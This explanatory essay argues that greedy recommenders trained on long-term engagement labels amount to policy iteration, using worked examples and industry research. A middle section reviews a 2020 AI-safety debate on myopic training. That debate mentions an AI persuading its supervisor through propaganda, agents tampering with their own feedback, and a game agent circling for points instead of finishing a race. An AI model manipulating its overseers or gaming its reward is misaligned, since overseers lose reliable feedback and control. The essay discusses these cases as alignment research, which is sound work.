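# Recommender systems that greedily maximise predicted long-term engagement: when they amount to reinforcement learning, and how far ahead they optimise

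## Recommenders, engagement metrics and sequential decisions

A recommender system is software that selects the few items a person sees from a stock too large to browse. The items may be videos, posts, songs, podcasts, products or other people's accounts. Most recommenders use a statistical model to predict how the person would respond to each item, then put the items with the best predictions at the top of the screen. The predicted response is usually a quick one, such as a click or a few minutes of watching, but some companies have begun to predict slower outcomes. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) describes podcast recommendations at the streaming service Spotify that are based on forecasts of the listening habit a show may start, a habit that can take months to unfold.

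A simple recommender of this slower kind forecasts, for each podcast, how many minutes the user will listen over the next 60 days if the app displays that podcast now. It displays the podcast with the highest forecast, and does the same again the next day. The software doesn't plan a sequence of recommendations, such as introducing a series on Monday and bringing it back on Thursday. Yet the 60-day total depends on what the app displays on later days, and engineers keep refitting the forecast to data that the system's own choices helped to produce. Maystre and colleagues remark that the quantity they estimate "appears to consider a single period decision-problem", although choosing by it gives better results over long horizons. A system without a planner may therefore choose much as a planner would, and policy iteration, a classic method of reinforcement learning, explains the connection.

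### How a feed is made

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), written by academic and industry specialists, divides the making of a feed into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation cuts the remaining items, which can number in the billions, to a short list, using methods that need little enough computation to run at that scale. Ranking gives each candidate a numerical score for this user at this moment. Re-ranking adjusts the order for other purposes. For instance, it may break up a run of posts from one source, because monotony may hold the user's attention today but tire them over a longer period.

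Most of the prediction happens in ranking. Models take in signals, which are facts about the user, the item and the context, and produce predictions, such as the probability that the user will click, comment or share. A formula called the value model multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weights are 1 for a click, 5 for a comment and 10 for a share. A post with predicted probabilities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01 for these actions scores 0.50. Another post, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.03, scores 0.70 and ranks higher, although the user is only a third as likely to click on it.

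The code X (2026) publishes for its "For You" feed has this structure. Retrieval collects posts from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere, and a transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) ranks them. According to X, the network predicts the probability of several kinds of engagement, and a weighted combination of these gives the final score. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that full ranking algorithms often have hundreds of terms and adjustments beyond this kind of weighted combination.

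A second design is more directly relevant to long-term prediction. Engineers use a rule to assign each past recommendation a value based on what the user did afterwards, then train a neural network to predict that value directly. The outcome a model learns to predict for each past recommendation is called its label. A label can be a click or total listening over the following 60 days. The label window, H, is the number of periods whose outcomes the label counts, so H is 60 days in the podcast example.

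Every design produces a policy, which is a rule for picking an item given the information the recommender has about the user. The policy is greedy if it shows the item with the highest predicted label and does no further planning.

### Engagement and retention

Cunningham and colleagues define engagement as an action that a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching. Retention describes the user rather than an item. It measures whether users actively choose to return to the platform, and the usual metrics are daily active users (DAU), monthly active users and the number of sessions. Engagement is easy to use as a training label because each action is tied to an item. A return visit is harder to use because it may follow several hundred recommendations from the past month, and there is no direct way to tell which of them led to it.

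Companies nonetheless care more about retention than engagement. Cunningham (2023) argues in *Ranking by Engagement* that platform leaders would give up a good deal of engagement for more daily active users, and a good deal of short-term daily active users for more in the long term, if anyone could show them with confidence that the trade would work. One sign of this priority is that most listed platforms publish a single non-financial metric in their quarterly earnings reports, the number of active users. The commercial reason is clearest for subscription services. Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues explain in *Deep learning for recommender systems* that satisfied Netflix members are more likely to keep paying, so the company can measure a recommender's value by the increase in the number who stay. Platforms funded by advertising earn more when people spend more time on them, and they also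 collect more data for targeting ads.

Platforms rank by engagement largely because it helps increase long-term use. Cunningham reports that people with engagement-ranked feeds typically show 1 to 9 per cent higher long-term DAU than people with chronological feeds, and spend at least 10 per cent more time. These figures compare a chronological feed with the whole production system, including its quality filters, so they do not isolate the effect of predicted engagement.

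Short-term engagement also often fails to predict whether people keep using a platform, according to *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta. YouTube ran into this problem early, and in 2012 it switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Retention is Netflix's "north star", but it is hard to optimise directly, as Pan, Tang and colleagues acknowledge in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (2024).

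The claim that a platform "maximises" something is ambiguous, because it might be true at any of four levels that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish. The first is the company's own goal, perhaps daily active users (DAU) or revenue. The second is the targets of individual teams, which typically cover six to twelve months and compare users who received the team's changes with a group who did not. The third is the metrics used to decide whether a new feature launches, usually after a test of one or two weeks. The fourth is the terms in the ranking formula. A company can pursue DAU while its formula contains only predicted clicks and shares, so how far ahead it optimises may depend on the level.

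### One retraining round

Engineers repeatedly replace a recommender's model after launch, and each cycle is one retraining round. With a 60-day label, the process might go as follows.

On 1 March the company deploys a model, and the policy based on it becomes the incumbent policy, the one in use. Throughout March the system logs, for every recommendation, what it had on record about the user, which item it displayed and what the user did. The label is the user's total listening over the following 60 days, so it is complete on 30 April for a recommendation from 1 March and on 30 May for one from 31 March. The engineers can then fit a new model to the whole month's data, using the user's record and the item to predict the 60-day total. When they deploy it, the greedy choice on its predictions becomes the new incumbent policy, and the system starts logging data under that policy.

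Interconnects' *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021) contrasts the textbook picture of a single agent that acts, learns and acts again with industrial practice, where one deployed model serves many users at once and is replaced hours, days or weeks later. Labels that take longer to observe lengthen this cycle. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2026) point out that waiting for the full outcome can take several weeks and slows learning, while quicker signals reflect the long-term goal only imperfectly. At Netflix, Pan and colleagues found that delaying policy updates until labels arrive leaves the policy out of date and makes it perform particularly badly on new titles, so they predict the missing feedback.

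The incumbent policy affects the logged data in two ways. First, it determines which items users could respond to. Steck and colleagues warn that training on such responses can amplify existing biases, because people interact more with whatever the system displays prominently. Second, the policy keeps recommending items throughout the label window, so the 60-day total for a podcast shown on 1 March includes listening that the same policy prompted on 2 March, 10 March and 20 April.

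### One user's week as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, and its vocabulary fits a recommender's interactions with a single user quite well. Suppose Ana opens a podcast app once a day and sees one recommendation on a banner. On Monday, the state is the app's record of her listening history, her device and the day of the week. The action is the podcast on the banner, and the reward is a number that scores the day's outcome, here the minutes she listens. Whatever she plays or ignores on Monday enters her history, so Tuesday begins in a different state, and the app picks again using its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state.

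The designers choose the reward. Maystre and colleagues, who also treat each day as one period, say it could be total engagement time or simply whether the user engaged with anything that day.

Suppose now that the app has two candidates for Monday's banner, with these invented consequences in minutes:

| Monday's banner | Monday | Each day, Tuesday to Sunday | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comedy special | 40 | 10 | 100 |
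| The first episode of a history series | 15 | 20 | 135 |

The comedy wins Monday and the series wins the week. To compare such streams of rewards, theorists add them up into a return, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward in period t. The following calculations differ only in γ, which sets the weight on Ana's later days. When γ is 0, only Monday counts, and the comedy leads the series by 40 to 15. At 0.5 the comedy still leads, by 49.8 to 34.7. The series overtakes it at about 0.75, and at 0.9 the series leads by 99.3 to 82.2.

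*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long survey of the field, explains that a discount factor of γ can also be read as a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at each step. In Maystre and colleagues' model, the user has a fixed probability each day of leaving for good, whatever the app recommends. If that probability is one in ten, γ is 0.9 and the relationship lasts about ten days on average; an average of 60 days requires a γ of roughly 0.983. By contrast, the 60-day listening total uses a label window, which gives full weight to every day inside it and none to the days after.

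Since nobody knows in advance what Ana will do, the useful quantities are averages. The value V of a state is the return to expect, on average, when a policy π makes all the choices from that state on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right]$$

The Q-value is the return to expect if the app shows a particular item a now, whether or not π would have picked it, and follows π afterwards:

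$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

Suppose the incumbent policy chooses the comedy on Monday, with no discounting over the week. Then V for Monday's state is 100 minutes. The Q-value of the series is 135 minutes, so choosing the series on Monday and following the policy for the rest of the week would gain 35 minutes.

That figure holds only if the incumbent policy recommends a series again after Ana has started it. Under a policy that never shows the same podcast twice, her later listening might drop from 20 minutes a day to 5, and the Q-value of the series would fall to 45, well below the comedy's 100. Maystre and colleagues make the same point about Spotify, where a first recommendation of a podcast may be worth much only if later ones are likely to show it again. A Q-value therefore depends on the item, the state and the policy. In a real app,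 that policy includes search results, playlists and every other recommender Ana encounters, most of them built by other teams.

### Prediction, bandits and reinforcement learning

Recommenders involve three kinds of machine learning problem, and much of the confusion about long-term optimisation comes from conflating them. In supervised prediction, a model learns from labelled past examples, and the only aim is accuracy. One example is predicting whether Ana will finish an episode, which involves no decision.

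In a contextual bandit, the system observes a context, picks an action and collects a reward, aiming to make that immediate reward as large as possible. The standard example in *Reinforcement Learning* is online advertising, where the context is the web page, the action is the advertisement and the reward is a click. The defining assumption is that the action affects the reward but not which context comes next.

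Reinforcement learning drops that assumption. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes the Markov decision process, the basic model of reinforcement learning, as a sequence of contextual bandits in which each context depends on earlier states and actions. Monday's banner changes what Ana will want on Tuesday, so the goal is to maximise the return over the whole sequence.

The greedy 60-day recommender does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Its model is trained by supervised learning, and it chooses as a bandit does, taking one action in one context at a time. Pan and colleagues describe recommendation at Netflix as a contextual bandit whose feedback may arrive as late as a subscription renewal. But a 60-day total adds up the results of many later recommendations, made in states that the first one helped bring about, so it looks much more like a return under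 the incumbent policy than an immediate reward.

Interconnects went further in 2021, arguing that any model in a loop of deployment and retraining takes on features of reinforcement learning, including its instability and its tendency to exploit a badly chosen reward. The argument is a persuasive analogy, but it does not establish what such a loop optimises or how far ahead.

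## What it means for a recommender to be myopic

Engineers often call a recommender without a planner "myopic", or short-sighted. People use the word for three different properties, and a recommender can have any of them without the others, so calling a system myopic doesn't establish how far ahead it optimises.

"Myopic" can describe three properties of a recommender. The first is a short label, meaning that the outcome the model predicts arrives almost at once, as a click does. Maystre and colleagues use the word this way when they compare their podcast system with the "myopic approaches pervasive in industry", which optimise short-term metrics. The second is greedy choice, which gives no weight to anything that happens after the period the label covers. In reinforcement learning terms, the system applies a discount factor of zero on top of the label, however long that period is. The third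 is short-sighted reasoning within the model, which means that it reaches its prediction without representing later events and drawing on them.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) uses the word more loosely still, calling an engagement-maximising algorithm myopic if it discounts future returns by any factor below 1. This definition would cover most of reinforcement learning, including a system with a γ of 0.983, whose average horizon is about 60 days.

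### Labels and choice rules vary separately

Pinterest, a site where people browse and save images, has changed the label its ranker is trained on, but the ranker still chooses greedily. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a label that adds up the valuable actions a user takes later in the session, such as saves and downloads. The label includes a discount factor, so actions further from the original recommendation count for less. Anything after the session gets no weight.

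In A/B tests on related images and notifications, the company randomly assigned users to control rankers, which predicted only immediate engagement, or test rankers, which also predicted the session label. Sessions with at least one meaningful action rose by 0.15 per cent for related images and 0.14 per cent for notifications. For notifications, weekly active users also rose by about 0.11 per cent. These effects are small, but both groups had greedy rankers, so the gains came from the label.

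A system can also combine short rewards with a long horizon. A full reinforcement learner might receive each day's listening minutes as its reward and choose items to maximise the discounted sum over all later days. In practice, the horizon isn't always long. Maystre and colleagues mention a news recommender with a discount factor of 0.4 and a product recommender with 0.9, each making one recommendation per step. A reward five recommendations later has about 1 per cent of the weight of an immediate one at 0.4, and 59 per cent at 0.9. A greedy ranker with a 60-day label gives full weight to the sixtieth day, so it may well include rewards to which the reinforcement learner gives almost no weight.

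| | Greedy choice: nothing after the label counts | Long horizon: later labels count too |
|---|---|---|
| **Short label** | Click ranker | Full reinforcement learner with daily minutes as its reward |
| **Long label** | 60-day podcast ranker; Pinterest's session ranker | Pinterest's ideal retention objective |

The unusual objective in the last cell is an ideal defined by Wang and colleagues. It is the discounted sum, over all recommendations, of whether the user returns within a set window after each one. If the windows overlap, one return visit counts several times. Pinterest treats this objective as its goal but trains on signals that arrive sooner.

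The table leaves out internal reasoning because any of its four cells could hold a model that represents the future or one that doesn't.

### A greedy learner can have a long-horizon policy

Greedy choice alone is little evidence that a recommender is myopic, though it sounds like the strongest evidence of the three properties. To see why, consider the optimal Q-value, written Q\*, which is the return to expect if the app shows an item now and the best possible policy makes every later choice. The Q-values in Ana's example instead assumed that the incumbent policy would continue.

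*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard definition in terms of the Bellman optimality operator, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The operator takes any set of Q-values and recalculates each one as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Q\* is the set of values that this recalculation leaves unchanged:

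$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the expectation averages over the ways the user might respond.

A long-horizon learner receives the reward r and maximises the discounted return, so its best policy is to show the item with the highest Q\* in every state. A greedy learner that receives Q\* as its label and maximises only the immediate label has the same best policy, because Q\* already includes the discounted future rewards. An observer could not tell the two finished systems apart by their behaviour.

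The translation works in the other direction too. Rearranging the equation turns any label Q into a reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a theoretical analysis of how rewards determine policies, proves that the original Q is the optimal Q-value for this new reward. Applying the Bellman operator to Q with the new reward adds back the term that the formula subtracted, which leaves Q unchanged. When γ is below 1, the operator brings any two sets of Q-values closer together, so Q is the only set it leaves unchanged. *From r to Q* (2024) proves a one-to-one version for language models, where adding a word leads to a single known next state, so no expectation over next states is needed.

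Suppose Ana's app will run only on Monday and Tuesday, and γ is 0.9. If the app shows a comedy on Monday, she listens for 40 minutes that day, and the best choice on Tuesday brings another 10. If it shows a series on Monday, she listens for 15 minutes, and the best choice on Tuesday brings another 50. The optimal Q-values are 49 for the comedy and 60 for the series, so a greedy learner trained on these values as labels shows the series. Subtracting the discounted Tuesday values, 9 and 45, leaves the original rewards of 40 and 15.

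The conversion produces stranger rewards when the label has nothing to do with listening. Suppose an editor gives the comedy 5 points and the series 8, and the best available score on Tuesday is 4 after the comedy and 9 after the series. The matching rewards on Monday are 1.4 for the comedy and −0.1 for the series. A long-horizon learner would still choose the series, for a total of 8 against 5, but no sensible designer would write down such a reward. The subtracted term lowers an item's reward in advance by as much as the opportunities it opens up would add later.

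Click probabilities convert in the same way, so even a click ranker's objective has a long-horizon counterpart with the same best policy. That doesn't make the click ranker far-sighted in any useful sense, because that depends on whether the label tracks later outcomes that someone cares about.

A 60-day listening total tracks them, but it isn't Q\*, because it stops after 60 days and depends on the incumbent policy's later choices. Even a model that fits such totals perfectly will reflect those choices, so a single round of training doesn't give it the best long-horizon policy.

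### The 2020 debate over myopic training

AI safety researchers debated this equivalence for AI agents in 2020. Several proposals would train an agent to maximise only a supervisor's approval of its next action, in the hope that it would have no reason to pursue dangerous long-term plans. Richard Ngo argued against the idea, and Rohin Shah, Abram Demski and Evan Hubinger were among those who responded.

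Ngo started from the fact that an agent with a discount factor of zero gets no credit for later results. To learn behaviour that is useful over a long period, it needs feedback that already includes an estimate of those results. Likewise, a greedy recommender can serve next month's goals only if its labels include information about next month.

Ngo then argued that such feedback takes a lot of work to provide. The Go-playing program AlphaGo could learn from a simple rule for telling when a game was won. Ngo thought its developers might have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to judge the long-term value of every move. Shah replied that someone has to forecast the distant effects of actions in any case, since nobody can wait a century to give feedback. For shorter tasks, a supervisor could watch a whole sequence of actions and then score each one.

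Ngo called this arrangement "semi-myopia", and a 60-day ranker is a fairly pure example. The company waits for the actual total, so nobody has to foresee anything. This part of Ngo's objection is therefore not persuasive here, although the delay is a drawback for the company.

The argument then relied on the conversion between Q-values and rewards. If feedback accurately reflects long-term consequences, an agent does well by working out how to reach valuable future states, whether it trains on rewards or Q-values. Training it greedily therefore does not remove its incentive to plan. Shah accepted this and agreed that next-step feedback does not necessarily produce short-sighted thinking.

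Another participant objected that the equivalence also covers harmless programs. A program that gives every action a random score and picks the highest also optimises some long-run reward, but nobody would expect it to seek power, so the existence of a matching reward is no evidence of danger. Ngo's conclusion still holds for the labels that concerned Ngo most, those accurate enough to train a capable agent.

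Ngo concluded that greedy training doesn't prevent manipulation either. For example, an AI might write a novel one paragraph at a time, with a supervisor who scores each paragraph by predicting how the book will continue. If the planned book contains persuasive propaganda, the supervisor may be persuaded by it while predicting, and then reward the paragraph that begins the plan. Ngo accepted that greedy and long-horizon training differ if an agent can tamper with its own feedback, because only a long-horizon agent has a systematic reason to seek out the moments when that feedback is inflated. But Ngo doubted that an agent would discover such tampering by accident.

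Hubinger saw an exception for agents that imitate their overseer. If the score measures only how closely an action matches what the overseer would have done, manipulating people doesn't raise it. This exception doesn't apply to engagement rankers, since their labels measure how users react.

### Errors in approval and errors in reward

Shah's main defence of myopic training was that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophic plan optimal, while a small error in approval probably won't. One agent trained to play a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, which a person judging each turn of the boat would not have approved of.

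Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. If its supervisor approves whatever seems likely to bring in more berries, that approval will encourage the same dangerous behaviour as a reward for berries would. Shah thought the supervisor would disapprove if they saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo thought a supervisor who noticed this could just as well lower the reward. They came to see their main disagreement as whether people can judge an action by anything other than its estimated consequences.

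The mathematics partly supports Shah. Xu shows that an error of size ε in the reward can shift the optimal Q-values by as much as ε/(1 − γ), because a long-horizon learner can collect the error repeatedly. An error of ε in the Q-values corresponds to a reward error of at most (1 + γ)ε. With γ = 0.983, a one-minute error in the daily reward can shift a Q-value by up to 59 minutes, while a one-minute error in the Q-values corresponds to a reward error of less than two minutes.

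These bounds limit the size of an error, but they do not show whether people make smaller errors when they give approval. They do not guarantee stable behaviour either. Xu also shows that when two actions are tied for best, an arbitrarily small change can switch the policy from one to the other. The switch does not lower the measured reward, but it may matter a good deal if the reward leaves out something important.

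A 60-day ranker gets little of the protection Shah described. Suppose the app logs one minute of autoplay a day that nobody hears. The label adds up the daily figures, so it can include 60 false minutes. This error is in the reward and accumulates before the ranker makes its greedy choice. There is also no supervisor to look at a recommendation and disapprove.

Demski agreed with Ngo that surface features, such as whether the feedback adds up several rewards, are a poor way to classify training. Demski saw "no significant difference" between ordinary Q-learning and training a greedy learner to imitate a Q-learner. Demski thought a useful definition of myopic training should pick out methods in which small errors in the training signal are unlikely to cause huge errors in outcomes. This would allow independent noise but rule out errors that spread from one judgement to many others. By that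 standard the 60-day ranker has a problem, even with a discount factor of zero, because the autoplay error affects every label whose window includes it. Random variation in listening is less of a concern because it largely averages out over many users.

### What happens inside the model

Hubinger accepted that the two training set-ups were the same but argued that they could produce different models. For example, a model that imitated a Q-learner would copy its quirks, while a model that pursued the reward directly would not. Hubinger cared mainly about this internal difference. Shah agreed that short-sighted thinking would be valuable but doubted that next-step training would produce it, and understood Ngo and Demski to have the same doubt.

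In a recommender, the difference might show up when something changes. Suppose the podcast app stops re-recommending a series after the first episode. A model that has only learned which shows went with high totals will keep favouring series until engineers retrain it. A model that forecasts from a representation of how the app works could adjust immediately if it had information about the change, though the two might have made identical choices until then.

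Language models provide the best evidence that a model can develop internal foresight even when each training label covers only a short horizon. Their basic training task is to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) point out in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that later predictions can reuse calculations made at earlier positions in the text, so ordinary training also adjusts those calculations to help the later predictions. They measured how much worse models perform under "myopic" training, which blocks this influence.

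Myopic models did much worse than ordinary ones on an artificial task that rewards preparing calculations in advance. Ordinary models had errors below 0.1, while myopic models had errors of about 1 or more, not far from the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero. On natural text, myopia made the small model GPT-2 only slightly worse, which suggests that the calculations it needed for the next token mostly happened to be useful later too. The loss in performance grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

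Rhyming verse is a more direct test, since a poet has to prepare for the rhyme before reaching it. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of 23 open models at the end of a couplet's first line to push the models towards a different rhyme. This changed both the last word of the second line and the words leading up to it. They found such planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

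*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) indicates, however, that a model can carry information about the future in a place where it does not use it. In the largest models of three families, Ma and Rui could read information about the coming rhyme from the internal activity at the line break. But when they replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with another rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63 per cent of attempts. The other models kept relying on the word they had to rhyme with.

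None of this work examined a recommender, and the comparison has limits. Anticipating a rhyme helps a language model predict the next word because human writers build their lines towards rhymes. Anticipating next week would help a click ranker less. The 60-day ranker has to forecast, but it could do so by simple association, such as learning that weekly shows tend to keep their listeners. A reinforcement learner may do even less, since in a small problem it can look up stored Q-values in a table. Researchers can't tell from the label or the discount factor which kind of reasoning a model uses, so they have to look inside it or test how it responds to change.

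### A ranker that predicts tomorrow's return

A ranker that predicts whether the user will return tomorrow, and shows the item with the highest probability, is harder to classify. Its choice is greedy, and its internal reasoning is unknown. Its label is long-term compared with a click but very short-term compared with a year of continued use. Unlike a click label, it would penalise a misleading headline that gets a click today but puts the reader off coming back.

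In an invented example, Ana has a 60 per cent chance of returning the day after she watches a cliffhanger, and a 40 per cent chance on each of the following 29 days. After the first lesson of a cookery course, her chances are 55 and 45 per cent. A ranker that maximises the chance of a return tomorrow picks the cliffhanger. A reinforcement learner could use the same outcome, whether she returns, as its daily reward and add it up over 30 days. It would predict 12.2 visits after the cliffhanger and 13.6 after the lesson, and so pick the lesson.

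Even within its one-day window, the ranker may be poor at optimising for return visits, because a return is hard to credit to any one recommendation. Any single item probably has a tiny effect on whether someone returns, and the model can separate good items from bad only by comparing many users who saw different selections. Wang and colleagues add that return labels are sparse as well as delayed, which is why Pinterest instead trains its rankers on behaviour within the session.

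## Why greedy choice on long-term predictions is policy iteration

Training once on long-term engagement totals does not produce the best long-horizon policy, because those totals depend on the later recommendations of the policy that was running when the data was collected. Repeated retraining can fix this without a planner. Each new policy changes the later recommendations, the next set of labels reflects that change, and under ideal conditions the policies eventually reach an optimal one.

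### The exact claim

Write $\pi_k$ for the policy in use during retraining round k. Suppose the model that engineers fit in that round predicts the Q-value of $\pi_k$ exactly, for every state and every item. The next policy then shows the item with the highest prediction:

$$\pi_{k+1}(s) = \arg\max_{a} Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)$$

This formula is the definition of policy improvement. If the engineers log new data under $\pi_{k+1}$, fit its Q-values and deploy the greedy choice on those, they carry out a second improvement. Repeating these steps is policy iteration. Under these conditions, retraining and policy iteration compute the same policies from the same quantities, so the analogy Interconnects drew between retraining and reinforcement learning holds exactly.

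*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), which describes work on YouTube's recommender, identifies both steps of policy iteration in the ordinary training and ranking of a production system. Training on long-term labels evaluates the policy that generated the last batch of data, and ranking greedily by the resulting predictions improves on that policy. The paper uses the broader term "generalized policy iteration", which also covers changing the policy before its evaluation is complete. Maystre and colleagues likewise describe their podcast update as a policy iteration step.

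The condition on the model is strict, and a 60-day total can meet it only approximately. But the predictions don't have to be exact, because the greedy choice depends only on the order of the items. If the model overestimated every podcast by 100 minutes for Ana, her banner would stay the same.

### An origin in mail-order catalogues

Policy iteration grew out of deciding which customers should receive a catalogue, a problem much like a recommender's. Howard (2002), in *Comments on the Origin and Application of Markov Decision Processes*, recalls working on it in the 1950s for the American retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company. The model had about 50 states, and customers moved between them once a season. The reward was the marginal profit from each move, less the cost of the catalogues. Sears could estimate the probabilities of these moves because it already kept its customer records on a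 mechanical addressing system.

The best mailing policy balanced expected immediate return against the effect on customers' later states, rather than maximising immediate return alone. The model predicted that it would raise profit by a few per cent, or several million dollars a year. When Sears applied the policy to all its customers, the results closely matched the prediction.

For the Sears calculation, Howard found that policy by value iteration, an older method that was slow on a vacuum-tube computer. The slowness led Howard to suspect that there might be a way to go directly to the best policy. After about six months of work, Howard arrived at policy iteration, published in 1960. Richard Bellman had described "iteration in policy space" by 1957. Howard did not know of it at the time, but thought that a thesis adviser might have passed on some of its influence.

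### Fresh and weary users

A small invented example shows what the rounds do. An app has two kinds of item. Bait, such as a show with a misleading title, holds people's attention today but tires them. A solid item holds them for less time and leaves them fresh, or lets them recover. The app makes one recommendation per period, γ is 0.9, and the user is always in one of two states:

| User's state | Item shown | Minutes now | Next state |
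|---|---|---:|---|
| Fresh | Bait | 10 | Weary |
| Fresh | Solid | 6 | Fresh |
| Weary | Bait | 4 | Weary |
| Weary | Solid | 3 | Fresh |

Bait brings more immediate minutes in both states, so suppose the first policy shows bait to everyone. A weary user then gives 4 minutes in every period, a discounted total of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 minutes. A fresh user gives 10 minutes and then becomes weary, a discounted total of 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 minutes.

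The engineers now fit a model to the long-term totals. Its prediction for a solid item is the value of showing one solid item and then going back to bait. For a fresh user this is 6 + 0.9 × 46 = 47.4, which beats 46. For a weary user it is 3 + 0.9 × 46 = 44.4, which beats 40. The new greedy policy therefore shows solid items to everyone. The following table gives the Q-values for each policy in turn, and the higher number in each pair determines the next policy:

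| Policy in use | Value, fresh / weary | Fresh user: bait / solid | Weary user: bait / solid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bait to everyone | 46 / 40 | 46 / 47.4 | 40 / 44.4 |
| Solid to everyone | 60 / 57 | 61.3 / 60 | 55.3 / 57 |
| Bait if fresh, solid if weary | 66.8 / 63.2 | 66.8 / 66.2 | 60.8 / 63.2 |

In the second round, the policy goes back to showing bait to fresh users. Under the first policy, bait reduced long-term engagement because weary users never recovered. Once the policy shows solid items to weary users, they recover after one period, so bait's extra 4 minutes outweigh the later loss. In the third row, the item with the higher number in each pair is the one the policy already shows, so further retraining changes nothing.

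The final policy alternates between bait and a solid item that lets the user recover, averaging 6.5 minutes a period. This pattern comes from two greedy rules, one for each state, which the rounds have fitted to each other. No part of the software contains a schedule or compares sequences of items.

A ranker that predicts immediate minutes never changes its first policy. For fresh users, it predicts 10 minutes from bait and 6 from the alternative; for weary users, it predicts 4 and 3. These predictions don't depend on what the app shows later, so retraining reproduces them in every round. The app keeps showing bait, and the user settles at 4 minutes a period.

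### Why a round cannot lower the return

The values in the table rise from each policy to the next, in both states. The policy improvement theorem guarantees that they never fall, provided the Q-values are exact. This isn't obvious, because each prediction assumes a single departure from the old policy, while the new policy departs from it in every period. Changes that each help on their own could in principle do harm together.

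The proof in Van Roy's lecture notes, *Policy Iteration* (2025), adds the departures one at a time. Here π is the old policy and π′ is the new one.

Following π′ for one period and then returning to π has value $Q^{\pi}(s,\pi'(s))$. This is at least as high as the value of following π throughout, because π′ picks the item with the highest Q-value. For a fresh user in the example, the value rises from 46 to 47.4.

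The same argument applies when the system follows π′ for two periods before returning to π. Whatever state the user is in after the first period, following π′ for one more period and then π is at least as good as following π from there. The second period of π′ therefore cannot lower the total value. For the fresh user, two solid items and then bait are worth 6 + 0.9 × 47.4 = 48.7.

A third departure brings the value to 49.8, and each later one adds a little more. In symbols, with the expectation taken under π′:

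$$V^{\pi}(s) \le \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_1)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 V^{\pi}(s_2)\right] \le \dots \le V^{\pi'}(s)$$

After n departures, the old policy affects the value only through a final term with weight $\gamma^n$, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The total therefore approaches the value of following π′ for ever, which is 60 minutes for the fresh user and 57 for the weary one.

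The argument relies on the first inequality holding in every state that the user might reach. If the new policy made a bad choice for weary users, the second step could fail for fresh users too, because bait would make them weary and the policy would then choose badly for them. The new policy can pick any item whose Q-value is at least the value of following the old policy, even if another item is better.

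### Why the rounds end at an optimal policy

If a round leaves the value of every state unchanged, every inequality in the chain is an equality, so the old policy's value in each state already equals its highest Q-value there. This is the Bellman optimality equation, which has only one solution, the value of an optimal policy. Van Roy concludes that each round either raises the value of at least one state or starts from a policy that is already optimal.

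If there are finitely many states and items, there are also finitely many policies that pick one item per state (four in the example). Values never fall, and at least one rises in every round before the optimum, so the process cannot return to an earlier, worse policy. It must therefore stop eventually, and it can stop only at an optimal policy.

Ties can keep the policy changing after the values have converged. RL Theory's lecture notes *Policy Iteration* point out that if two items are equally good in some state, successive policies may switch between them forever unless the algorithm breaks ties consistently. Recommendations would then change after each retraining without any gain in the return.

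### What the equivalence covers

The retraining loop and policy iteration make the same updates, so if they start from the same policy, they produce the same next one. They also stop changing at the same policies, which are those already greedy on their own Q-values, and every such policy is optimal. A system that doesn't explicitly search over sequences can therefore end up with the policy that an exhaustive search would find.

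This holds when the loop controls the whole policy, but a team usually controls only one part of an app, such as the banner. Maystre and colleagues show that improving the banner alone, with everything else held fixed, cannot lower the return. They add that repeating such updates separately for each component would in theory reach the true optimum, but it need not. Suppose users listen for 10 minutes a day if the banner and the search page both promote series A, for 20 if both promote series B, and not at all if they promote different series. Starting from A on both, either team would lose those 10 minutes by switching alone, so neither team's improvement step changes anything and the app stays at half the achievable listening time.

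The equivalence also doesn't cover how a real system obtains its Q-values. Policy iteration needs no exploration because it takes as given the value of every item in every state, including items that the policy never shows. A recommender that learns from its own logs does need exploration. In the example, once the app shows solid items to everyone, its new logs contain no bait. The second round depends on knowing that bait has a value of 61.3 for a fresh user, and the engineers can learn this only if the app still shows bait occasionally or if the model extrapolates correctly from other data.

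The equivalence also does not show how the model reasons, because a table of four stored numbers could produce every policy in the example.

### How many rounds it takes

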